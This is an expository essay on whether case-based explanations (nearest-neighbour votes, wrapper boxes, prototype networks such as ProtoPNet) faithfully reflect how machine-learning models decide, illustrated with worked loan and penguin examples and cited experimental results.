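# Whether case-based explanations reflect how a model actually decides

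## What a case-based explanation claims about a model

A case-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision by showing past examples beside it. If an auditor asks why a bank's software granted a loan, for example, the answer might be the file of an earlier applicant who had similar finances and also received a loan. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that doctors argue similarly when they cite case studies to support a treatment. Anyone can follow such an explanation without mathematics, but it is harder to tell what it claims about the model.

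Here, a model is a procedure that takes a description of something (an applicant, a tumour, a photograph) and returns a decision about it. In training, a program derives this procedure from examples with known outcomes. A case is a stored example together with its outcome. The query is the new input for which someone wants the model's decision explained.

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sums, and passes the resulting list of numbers to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on the cases are close to the known outcomes. After that, the network uses only its weights, so deleting every case would not change how it decides. The list of numbers that a late layer produces for an input is the input's embedding,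 the network's internal representation of it.

Cases can be represented as points in a space with one axis for each feature. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) does this for drinkers whom a system classes as over or under the legal limit for driving, with features such as body weight and units of alcohol consumed. The decision boundary is the set of points where the decision changes. With a single feature, the boundary can be a single number.

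### One loan, two models

Suppose a bank has records of six past loan applicants, each described only by a credit score. It refused the applicants with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and granted loans to those with 5, 8 and 9. A new applicant has a score of 5.4.

The one-nearest-neighbour method keeps the six cases, finds the one closest to the query and copies its outcome. The query lies 0.4 from case 5, 2.4 from case 3 and 2.6 from case 8, so the method copies case 5's outcome and grants the loan. Its decision boundary is a score of 4, halfway between the highest refused score and the lowest granted one.

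Another way is to write refusal as -1 and grant as +1 and draw a straight line through the six points by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The average score is 28/6, or about 4.67, and the average outcome is 0. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, 16, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the scores, 53.33. That gives 0.3, and the line is

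f(x) = 0.3x - 1.4.

The bank grants a loan when f(x) is positive, which is when x is above 4.67. For the query, f(5.4) = 0.22, so this applicant gets the loan too. The line is about the smallest fitted-weight model there is. Once training has produced the numbers 0.3 and -1.4, the bank no longer needs the files to make decisions.

Both models give the right outcome on all six cases, and both grant the query. Either decision could therefore be given the same explanation, that the loan was granted because an applicant with a score of 5 got one. Recalculating the line without case 5, or rewriting its output as a weighted sum over the six cases, would help determine whether the explanation is true of each model, but we first need to specify which of at least three meanings of "because" we are using.

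### What "because of this case" can mean

Taken literally, a case-based explanation claims that the model compared the query with a stored case and used the comparison to decide. In 1996 David Leake, a researcher in case-based reasoning (solving new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones), pointed out that case-based systems, unlike neural networks, base their results on actual prior cases, which a user can inspect. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, quote his remark while arguing that cases can explain neural networks as well. But Leake credited case-based systems with this advantage because they used the cases to reach their results. If a neural network reached the result and the cases were retrieved afterwards, showing them needs a different justification.

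*The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) concludes that these explanations should be deployed only with k-nearest-neighbours, a method that takes a vote among the k closest cases, or something similar. Dodge said in a talk that with any other model, "you are lying to people". In the loan example, the nearest case to a score of 4.5 is still case 5, so one-nearest-neighbour grants the loan, but the line gives -0.05 and refuses it. Explaining the line's decision by the nearest case would mean giving a granted loan as the reason for a refusal. Dodge and his co-authors found the same mismatch in a model that predicted reoffending. For 16% of their test data, fewer than half of the past individuals with identical features shared the label that the explanation was supposed to support.

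"Because" can also mean that the case shaped the model during training, so that without it the output for the query would be different. The size of that difference is the case's influence. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), describes an influential case as one that bends the decision boundary. A claim of influence depends on what a second model, trained without the case, would output, though nobody may ever have trained that model. The claim can hold even for a case that looks nothing like the query. For example, the applicant with a score of 9 helped determine the slope of the line, which affects the output at 5.4.

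Finally, the note may mean that the model represents and treats the case and the query alike. Lipton's example is a tumour that a model classifies as malignant "because to the model it looks a lot like these other tumors". The words "to the model" mean that the measure of similarity must come from the model itself. One such measure is the distance between two embeddings, a method that Lipton traces to Caruana and colleagues in 1999. If the measure compares raw features instead, Poché and colleagues note, the result is an analysis of the data that reveals little about the model's inner workings. Even with a good measure, the claim doesn't specify in what respect the case and the query are alike. A person shown two objects that are both red and round may suppose that the colour mattered when the model relied on the shape.

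None of these claims implies the others. If the bank's archive held a second, identical case at 5, one-nearest-neighbour would consult one of the two, but deleting that one would still result in a grant because the other would take its place. The model would have consulted a case that had no influence on the decision. Conversely, all the cases went into fitting the line, but the line consults none of them when it decides. An applicant who was never in the training data may also have nearly the same embedding as the query. The network then treats the two alike, even though that applicant neither affected its training nor was consulted in its decision.

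### Consulting cases and changing smoothly

A model can decide by comparing inputs with past cases, change its output gradually as the input changes, do both, or do neither. Similar answers to similar inputs therefore don't show that the model compares those inputs with past cases.

One-nearest-neighbour uses stored cases, and its output changes abruptly, from -1 at every score below 4 to +1 at every score above. With two features, its boundary consists of straight pieces that meet at corners, each piece halfway between a granted and a refused case. Kernel-weighted averaging also uses stored cases, but its output changes smoothly. A function called the kernel weights each stored case by its distance from the query, and the output is the weighted average of the outcomes. If the kernel falls off gradually, a small move of the query changes the weights, and so the output, only slightly.

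An ordinary neural network is continuous and consults nothing. Nugent and Cunningham sketch one that predicts the alcohol in a person's blood from the time since drinking stopped. The learned curve climbs, peaks and comes down again, and the network returns a point on it. Neighbouring times get neighbouring predictions because the curve has no breaks, and no earlier drinker enters into the calculation. (The curve of a real network may have kinks or very steep stretches. And the final yes or no flips suddenly in any model. The continuity belongs to the number behind it.)

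The remaining models neither consult cases nor change gradually. A simple example is a bank's rule that grants every loan above a score of 4. Except for the tie at exactly 4, this rule agrees with one-nearest-neighbour on every possible applicant, yet it stores one number and no cases. Watching a model's decisions therefore cannot establish that it consults its cases, and one has to look at how it computes those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that much of the work on testing explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption to which the bank's rule is a counterexample.

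### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly warn against confusing two qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge would have been better off without it.

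Cases are especially prone to this because they are true regardless of how the model works. Nugent and Cunningham see the approach's great strength as showing users real past events, whose validity is not in question, and they expect people who distrust an opaque system to find facts more persuasive than abstract rules. They may be right, but the record establishes only that the bank once lent to somebody with a score of 5. It doesn't show whether the line granted 5.4 because of that loan, and people can easily forget to ask because the record itself is not in doubt.

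Studies disagree on how convincing people find case-based explanations. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, describe what they believe to be the first experiment on the question, in which 37 people compared predictions of blood alcohol that came with a past case, with a rule or with no explanation. Nugent and Cunningham cite the same work as evidence that cases convince better than rules in some domains. Dodge reports two studies in which participants compared four styles of explanation and judged the case-based style the least fair or among the least appropriate. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical individuals, of whom little more than half had reoffended. Dodge also quotes a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples persuaded users to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong. Results like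 these could not show that a model used the cases, because they only measure how plausible people find the explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgment to evaluate whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning. People cannot judge this, because if they understood the reasoning they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better with the explanation does not help either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Cases could have the same effect if a system showed sensible-looking ones beside correct decisions and odd ones beside errors.

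Two of their other cautions apply here. First, a model advertised as "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other, even if it does consult cases. Nugent and Cunningham concede that a retrieval system may hold much of its knowledge in the formula that ranks cases by similarity, so the retrieved case is only part of the process. Second, faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and some counterexample will always turn up, so it is more useful to know for which tasks and regions of the input space an explanation is faithful enough than to ask whether it is completely faithful.

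### How the model works, and whether its answer is right

People who ask why a model gave an answer may want to understand how the model produced it or why the answer is a good one. Gates and Leake call the first transparency and the second justification. Lipton makes a related distinction between how a model works and what else it can tell us, and he places explanation by example in the second category. He holds that such an explanation may be useful without revealing the mechanism. Cummins and Bridge say they intend the cases they retrieve as justification.

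Dodge illustrates the difference with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. That answer describes banks, whereas "I wanted the money" would have been transparent about Sutton himself. To justify the robbery, he would have needed a reason why it was a good thing to do. Dodge thinks that case-based explanations, like Sutton's answer, describe only the surroundings of a decision.

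Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies that this is too hasty, and that a case's value depends on how it was chosen and what the recipient wants. If similar problems in a domain tend to have similar solutions, and the earlier case was decided correctly, the case gives some assurance about the outcome but none about the process. He grants that the condition can fail. One explanation that participants disliked justified an insurance rating by pointing to Claire, a customer with a similar driving record who later had one accident. Accidents depend so much on chance that Claire's is poor evidence about anyone else's, so the participants were right to be sceptical.

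Leake holds that the retrieved case also explains something about the model's process when the similarity measure is coupled to the factors the model uses. He and Dodge disagree largely because they interpret the explanation differently. Dodge takes it to claim that the model consulted the case, which a neural network does not do. Leake requires only that the model treat the case and the query alike, and a neural network may do that.

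In the loan example, case 5 can help justify lending to an applicant who scores 5.4. If the bank was right to lend at a score of 5, and higher scores mean safer borrowers, it is hard to see why it should turn away 5.4. This argument is equally good whether the decision came from one-nearest-neighbour, the line or a clerk's coin toss. Leake therefore holds that any well-chosen case may help establish trust in an answer, but that trust in the system requires cases whose selection depends on how the system reasons.

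## Models that decide by a vote of stored cases

One-nearest-neighbour copies the outcome of a single case, so one misjudged or misrecorded file can settle a decision. The k-nearest-neighbour method (kNN) instead takes a vote among the k closest cases. Refusals again count as -1 and grants as +1. A plain vote adds up the k outcomes, and the sign of the total is the decision. For k = 5 and the applicant who scores 5.4, the closest cases are those at 5, 3, 8, 2 and 9, in order of distance. Three of these applicants got loans and two did not, so the total is +1 and the bank grants the loan.

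A distance-weighted vote gives nearer cases more weight. The distances are 0.4, 2.4, 2.6, 3.4 and 3.6. If each case's weight is 1 divided by its distance, the granted cases contribute 2.50, 0.38 and 0.28, and the refused ones 0.42 and 0.29. Grant now wins by 3.16 to 0.71, and case 5, at distance 0.4, supplies almost two thirds of the total weight.

In both versions, the five cases with their outcomes and weights fully account for the vote because they are the only terms in the sum. Anyone who adds them up again will reach the same decision. Dodge exempts kNN from his objection for this reason.

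The account needs a rule for ties. An applicant with a score of exactly 5 has four certain neighbours, two granted and two refused, and the cases at 1 (refused) and 9 (granted) are equally far away, so either could be the fifth. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, resolve such ties in favour of the positive outcome, here a loan. Under the opposite rule, the bank would refuse the loan on the same six files.

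The weighting scheme matters too, especially when many cases vote. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) compared several schemes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Copying the label of the nearest photograph was right 81.1% of the time. A plain vote reached 83.2%, and weights that fall exponentially with distance reached 83.3%, or 83.6% with a steeper fall. All of these voting schemes became less accurate as the number of voters grew, apparently because they gave distant photographs too much weight. To avoid this, the researchers ignored the distances and weighted each photograph by 1/(2 + rank), where rank is its place in the order of closeness. This also reached 83.6%, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling as they added more voters.

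### Wrapper boxes

Raw distances work poorly for voting on photographs and sentences. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, tried kNN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and got 33.9% accuracy. Measuring distance between a trained network's embeddings raised this to 64.7%. Practical voting models therefore usually contain a neural network.

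Su, Li and Lease (2023) describe a general method for building such a model in *Wrapper Boxes*. They first train a language model on a classification task in the usual way. Then they run every training text through it and average the numbers from the second-to-last layer over the text's tokens (words or fragments of words) to get one embedding per text. Finally, they replace the last layer with an older, simpler kind of model. When a new text arrives, the network computes its embedding and the simple model uses it to make the decision.

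They tried this with three simple models. The kNN version takes a plain vote of the five nearest training texts. The decision tree applies a series of thresholds to the numbers in a text's embedding to sort the text into one of several end points, called leaves, then gives it the majority label of the training texts in that leaf. The clustering version, which they call L-means, sorts the training texts into two or three groups, labels each group by majority, and gives a new text the label of the group whose centre is closest.

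Su and colleagues describe all of these as case-based, but only kNN uses stored cases for every decision. They note that the training data could be thrown away once the tree is built, because the tree needs only its questions and the label of each leaf. The same is true of the clusters. Showing the cases in a leaf accurately explains its label, because their vote determined it, but that vote took place once, before the query arrived.

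The experiments used the language models BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large on two datasets. ToxiGen consists of English statements written by the language model GPT-3, and Su and colleagues used the 9,900 that people had rated for toxicity. e-SNLI has about 569,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of test items that each version classified correctly.

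| Dataset | Language model | Original network | kNN | Tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART | 80.9 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa | 82.8 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| e-SNLI | BART | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

The kNN version always loses less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, however, the share of toxic statements caught fell by 5.6 points under kNN and by 11.9 points under the tree, which would matter to a forum moderator. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because both versions also raised fewer false alarms.

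Su and colleagues also wrapped four larger models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the wrappers did much better than the models alone. But the models had only a written instruction to work from, while the wrappers had learned from thousands of labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a model's accuracy a wrapper preserves. Su and colleagues also had to fit a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum classifier) to the embeddings and have the wrappers use its scores to get these results. Two texts then count as neighbours if the regression gives them similar scores, so the regression makes much of the decision before any case votes.

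According to the paper, the wrapper is not meant to imitate the network, the two can disagree, and the cases faithfully explain "*the wrapper boxes* (interpretable classic models), *not* the original neural model." Similar accuracy doesn't establish how often the two agree. DeBERTa was wrong on 17.2% of the ToxiGen test statements and its kNN wrapper on 16.3%. If they had made their mistakes on different statements, they would have disagreed on a third of the test set. They share an embedding, so the real figure is probably far lower.

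### How many of the voters to show

A complete account of a vote can be too long to read. In the extreme case, one of the two ToxiGen clusters made with DeBERTa's embeddings contains 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and all 5,180 counted toward the cluster's label. The builder of a voting model can show every voting case and overload the reader, show a few and omit the rest, or let fewer cases vote and perhaps lose accuracy. How many cases a reader can manage depends on what they are. Su and colleagues suggest that three or five tweets are manageable, but that even one scientific paper may be overwhelming.

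An explanation that leaves out some of the voting cases can contradict the decision it explains. Suppose another bank receives an application with a score of 5.4, and the five nearest files are refusals at 5.2 and 5.7 and grants at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.2. A plain vote grants the loan by 3 to 2. If the bank shows the applicant only the two nearest files to keep its letter short, she sees two refusals given as the reason her loan was granted.

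This also happens with real data. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, kNN classified a statement against government services for people who cannot help themselves as benign, but the nearest training text was labelled "harmful". For such cases, they suggest showing the nearest neighbours whose majority agrees with the decision. At the second bank, that could mean showing the three grants, which are enough to prove the result because only two of the five votes remain. But an applicant whose five neighbours had all received loans would get the same kind of letter, so the bank should at least add that the vote was 3 to 2.

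Letting fewer cases vote makes a complete explanation shorter, but it can change the decision. With k = 3, the second bank counts two refusals and one grant, so it turns the applicant down. Whether a smaller k makes the model worse overall depends on the data. In early experiments, Su and colleagues found little difference between values of k from 1 to 9, so on tasks like theirs a model may be able to give short, complete explanations and perform almost as well.

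Distance weights can help too, because they concentrate the vote in a few cases. At the first bank, case 5 had 65% of the total weight, so the other four together could not have outvoted it, and showing case 5 with its share of the vote is enough to prove the outcome. The same works for any weighted vote in which the cases shown all support the decision and together hold more than half the weight. However, weighting also changes the model. At the second bank, weighting each case by 1 divided by its distance would give the refusals 8.33 and the grants 4.92, so the applicant would again be refused.

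### Other ways to arrange the vote

Wrapper boxes build on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) developed mainly to detect inputs that a network has no good basis for classifying. To classify a query, the method takes votes at each layer of the network from the 75 training cases whose internal representations are closest to the query's. For every possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label. It then calculates what fraction of several hundred held-out examples with known labels had at least as many neighbours whose labels differed from their own. The method chooses the label with the highest fraction. Papernot and McDaniel call this fraction credibility, and it indicates how well the training data support the decision.

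Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographed house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The credibility score worked as its designers intended. On pictures of letters, the digit classifier's average credibility was 6%, while the ordinary network assigned its answers an average probability of 33%.

The method is less satisfactory as an explanation. A four-layer network would have 300 voting cases, and the held-out examples also affect the result, but Papernot and McDaniel's demonstration shows only ten cases. A well-known image classifier had labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and they retrieved the ten nearest training pictures. These showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air, so the researchers conjectured that the ball had contributed to the mistake.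 They may be right, but they selected all ten pictures from the class the network had predicted, using only the last hidden layer, so neighbours from other classes could not have appeared.

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) goes back to a single layer and a plain vote, in which each of the k neighbours has a weight of 1/k. Its method, EBE-DNN, is close to the kNN wrapper box, but the paper tests it with embeddings from each of the 20 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) of the image network ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, the method roughly matched the network's accuracy with embeddings from layers 16 and 19, but did much worse with layer 15. On two easier datasets, middle layers gave the best results. The number of neighbours mattered less than the choice of layer, and the paper suggests ten for CIFAR-10.

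The layer also determines which cases the reader sees. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first few layers retrieved pictures with similar colours, middle layers retrieved cars with similar fronts, and the deepest layers retrieved vehicles more generally, some of which didn't look much like the car. Each set accurately explains the vote at its own layer. Dong and colleagues also infer which properties ResNet18 relies on from what the retrieved pictures have in common. They note, for instance, that all the neighbours of one cat have triangular ears, but this is weak evidence that the ears mattered, because almost any ten pictures of cats would have that in common.

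Ye and colleagues, including the David Leake of the dispute with Dodge, made the vote itself trainable. In their model, NN-kNN, each stored case has a learned radius, within which it responds to a query, and a learned weight, which determines how much its response counts. The model also learns which features matter in measuring distance, and it can learn different feature weights for different cases. To save computation, it compares each query with a sample of the cases, typically 500.

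When the researchers trained the embedding and the vote together, NN-kNN reached 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.9% for a small conventional network of similar design. On house numbers, it reached 86.7%, compared with 87.5%. With an embedding from an already trained network, it did worse than plain kNN on both datasets. The researchers stopped training each model when its accuracy on the test data levelled off, so all of these figures may be somewhat too high, but the comparison is still informative.

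NN-kNN computes its answer from the responses of the stored cases, so those cases cause its decisions. However, a complete account of a decision is long because it includes the learned weights and radii and every case in the sample that responded. The examples in the paper show only the top few cases. For instance, the model correctly rated the film review "I loved looking at this movie" as positive. The first case shown is labeled "very positive" and the second "negative". Neither has the label the model gave, so the cases that led the model to answer "positive" must be among those left out. Ye and colleagues plan a formal evaluation of the model's interpretability but have not yet reported one.

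### What the vote leaves unexplained

All of these designs have the same weakness. Anyone can inspect the vote, but a neural network selects the cases that are counted, and its embedding is as hard to understand as before. A bank could show an applicant all five cases used in her decision and still be unable to tell her why those five, out of thousands, counted as similar to her.

The embedding may account for nearly all of the model's accuracy. Training pushes a network to separate the classes in its last layers, after which almost any simple rule can tell them apart. Su and colleagues' results suggest this. If two or three cluster centres can replace hundreds of thousands of training cases with a loss of less than three points of accuracy, the individual cases can't be contributing much to the vote. The cases also affect decisions outside the vote, because they trained the network that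 measures their similarity. Deleting a case from the archive removes its vote but not its effect on the embedding.

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) address this last problem by training the embedding only on computer-generated abstract shapes and textures, so real photographs enter the model only as stored cases. Removing a photograph then removes all of its influence, and repeating the vote without it shows exactly what difference it made. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.6% of the stored photographs changed any test prediction when removed.

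This lowers accuracy considerably on general photographs. The best embedding of this kind reached 37.9% on ImageNet, compared with 47.3% for one trained on real photographs of places and 68.9% for one trained on ImageNet itself. It did better on narrower tasks. On flower species it reached 75.2%, compared with 59.5% for the embedding trained on places. The method makes the role of each case clear, but it doesn't make similarity any easier to understand. Many of its errors came from neighbours that resembled the query region by region but showed a different kind of object.

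Another reply is to explain the similarity as well as the vote. Barceló and colleagues argue that a list of neighbours is of little use when each case has hundreds of features and nobody knows which matter. They propose computing which features of the query are enough to guarantee its outcome, or what minimal change would reverse it. In their example, one-nearest-neighbour recognises a handwritten 4, and changing 13 of its 784 pixels would make the classifier label it a 9. Several versions of this computation are intractable in the worst case, but with one neighbour, hundreds of features and thousands of cases, it took them less than two minutes. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) pursues the same goal by rewriting kNN as a three-layer network with an identical decision boundary, so that methods for measuring feature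 importance can be applied to it.

These methods work well when the reader can understand the features, such as credit scores or pixels. In a wrapper box, the vote is among embeddings, and learning that the 212th number in an embedding was decisive would not help a reader. Someone would have to trace that number back through the network to the words or pixels, which again requires explaining a neural network.

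### Replacing the network or keeping it

One option for someone who has a trained network and needs case-based explanations is to let the voting model make the decisions. An explanation that shows all the voters and their weights is then a complete account of the final step. The loss of accuracy may be negligible, as it was for Su and colleagues, or noticeable. On ImageNet, a single fitted layer reached 86.3% accuracy, and Geirhos and colleagues' best vote on the same embedding scored 2.7 points lower. They reached 88.5% by giving 50 neighbours to the language model Gemini and asking it for the answer, but then Gemini made the decision, so there was no vote to show. An organisation that uses a voting model must also keep its old cases and have permission to show them to strangers, which a bank or a hospital may not have.

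Replacing the model also changes some decisions. The first bank's fitted line grants every loan above a score of 4.67, whereas a plain vote of five stored cases grants loans only at scores of 5 or higher. An applicant with a score of 4.8 would be approved under the line but refused, by 3 to 2, under the vote. The bank would therefore have to test the voting model as a new model.

The other option is to keep the network and retrieve neighbours only to explain its decisions. Applicants get the same decisions as before, but the explanation is no longer guaranteed to reflect how the model decided, even for a query such as 5.4, on which the line and the vote agree.

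## Networks that compare inputs with learned prototypes

A prototype network compares each query with a small set of vectors that represent typical training cases or parts of them, so it doesn't have to keep a full archive of cases. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, an image classifier called ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"). Its prototypes represent parts of pictures, such as a bird's head or wing. Each explanation pairs a part of the query with the part of a training picture that it supposedly resembles.

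### From a photograph to a decision

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet's first component, the encoder, consists mostly of layers from an ordinary image network. It turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, here called patch vectors, each nominally representing one region of the photograph.

The network also stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. Each is a vector of the same length as a patch vector. To look for a prototype in a photograph, the network measures the distance d from the prototype to each of the 49 patch vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

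s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the distance is 0. Only the highest of the 49 scores counts, so it doesn't matter where in the photograph the match occurs. In one example, a picture of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Under the formula, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

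The last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds up the products separately for each species. The species with the highest total is the network's answer.

Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together. It also pushes at least one patch vector from each training picture close to a prototype of the picture's own species, and all the picture's patch vectors away from the prototypes of other species. At this point a prototype is a list of learned numbers that need not match any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training picture of the same species, so that each prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts the weights of the last layer and pushes those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero.

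Projection can change decisions, as the loan example shows. Suppose a network keeps one prototype per outcome, with equal weights, and training has placed each at its group's average score, 2 for refused applicants and 7.33 for granted ones. The bank then grants loans to applicants who score above 4.67, the midpoint. The granted case nearest to 7.33 is at 8, so projection moves the prototype there and the boundary moves to 5. An applicant who scores 4.8 would have received a loan before projection but is refused after it. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct after projection if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead.

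The applicant at 5.4 gets the loan either way. After projection, the similarity formula gives 0.14 for case 8 and 0.08 for case 2, so the explanation would show her case 8. Case 5 is much closer to her, but it is not a prototype, so the network doesn't compare her with it. Case 5 affected the decision only earlier, by helping to determine the average.

### The case for built-in prototypes

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. ProtoPNet is an attempt at such a model for images. Chen and colleagues point out that its similarities are "actually used during classification". They contrast this with searching any trained image network for pictures that strongly activate one of its filters and calling them prototypes, since the network does not use those pictures in its calculation.

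The similarity scores in ProtoPNet's explanations are part of how it decides. When it identified a red-bellied woodpecker, it reported a similarity of 6.499 to a typical head of that species and 4.392 to a typical wing. Each score was multiplied by a weight and added to the sum that decided the answer. ProtoPNet is therefore an exemplar-based model, meaning one that uses stored cases, or vectors taken from them, each time it decides. The claim that it compared the query with a stored case is literally true, at least for the few cases that supplied prototypes.

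The design loses little accuracy. With six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the corresponding ordinary network to 2.9 points above it. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time, but a combined explanation has three times as many prototypes.

A complete explanation would list all 2,000 similarities and their weights. People see only a few picture fragments with highlighted regions, and the claim that the network used the similarities in classification doesn't automatically apply to that display.

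### The same explanation for opposite decisions

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an invented example to show how a short list of prototypes can mislead. A network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives each prototype's similarity score for two photographs and its weight for each species.

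| Prototype | Score, first photograph | Score, second photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For the first photograph, the emperor's total is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal's is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network answers "royal penguin". If the explanation shows only the prototype with the highest score, it shows a royal penguin's beak, which seems sensible. In the second photograph, the same beak has the highest score, 8, and the royal's total is still 115. But the emperor's total is now 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network answers "emperor penguin" with the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak.

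Leaving out some prototypes is like showing only some of the voters in a voting model, but the weights make the omission harder to notice. A reader who sees the highest similarity score may assume that it determined the prediction, even though several lower scores can outweigh it.

As a remedy, Soria and colleagues keep adding facts until the facts guarantee the decision. An abductive latent explanation is a set of statements about a query's internal representation, and any input for which they all hold would get the same answer. Barceló and colleagues also look for sufficient features of the query, but the statements in Soria and colleagues' method concern similarities to prototypes, which are easier to discuss than single pixels.

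The simplest procedure lists prototypes in descending order of score and checks after each one whether the answer is settled. It assumes that every unlisted score lies between 0 and the lowest listed score, and gives each the value that most favours the rival class. In the first photograph, if only the royal's beak is listed, with a score of 8, the first three prototypes could score as high as 8 and the crest could score 0. The emperor would then win by 216 to 120, so one prototype is not enough.

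The next prototype on the list is the emperor's neck patch, at 3, so no unlisted score can exceed 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back score 3 and the crest scores 0, which gives the emperor 81 and the royal 95. Two prototypes are therefore enough to settle the answer. The second is evidence for the wrong species, so a display limited to prototypes of the predicted species would leave it out, even though it rules out the second photograph.

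### How long a guaranteed explanation is

Real networks need many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many prototypes the simple procedure had to list to guarantee the answer.

| Dataset | Initial number of prototypes | Average needed | When the network was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
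| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | no errors sampled |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pet) | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Bird species (CUB-200-2011) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flower species (Oxford Flowers) | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

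They conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations from these networks, which show ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average. Correct answers about cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many of them may have needed ten or fewer. The test is also strict, since it covers every combination of scores that fits the listed ones, including combinations that no photograph could produce. Even so, correct answers about birds needed 217 prototypes on average, so ten prototypes are unlikely to guarantee many of them.

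Known distances between prototypes can sometimes shorten the list of statements. If a patch vector lies at distance 1 from prototype A, and A lies at distance 5 from prototype B, the patch vector must be between 4 and 6 away from B, so stating one similarity limits what others can be. For correct answers on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average from 36.9 statements to 6.6. But in networks with a larger grid, each statement covers only one patch vector, and correct answers about birds needed an average of 671 statements. Wrong answers about birds needed all 98,000 pairings of 49 patch vectors with 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues accept that people cannot use explanations this long, but they treat the length as a finding about the networks, whose answers depend on that many comparisons.

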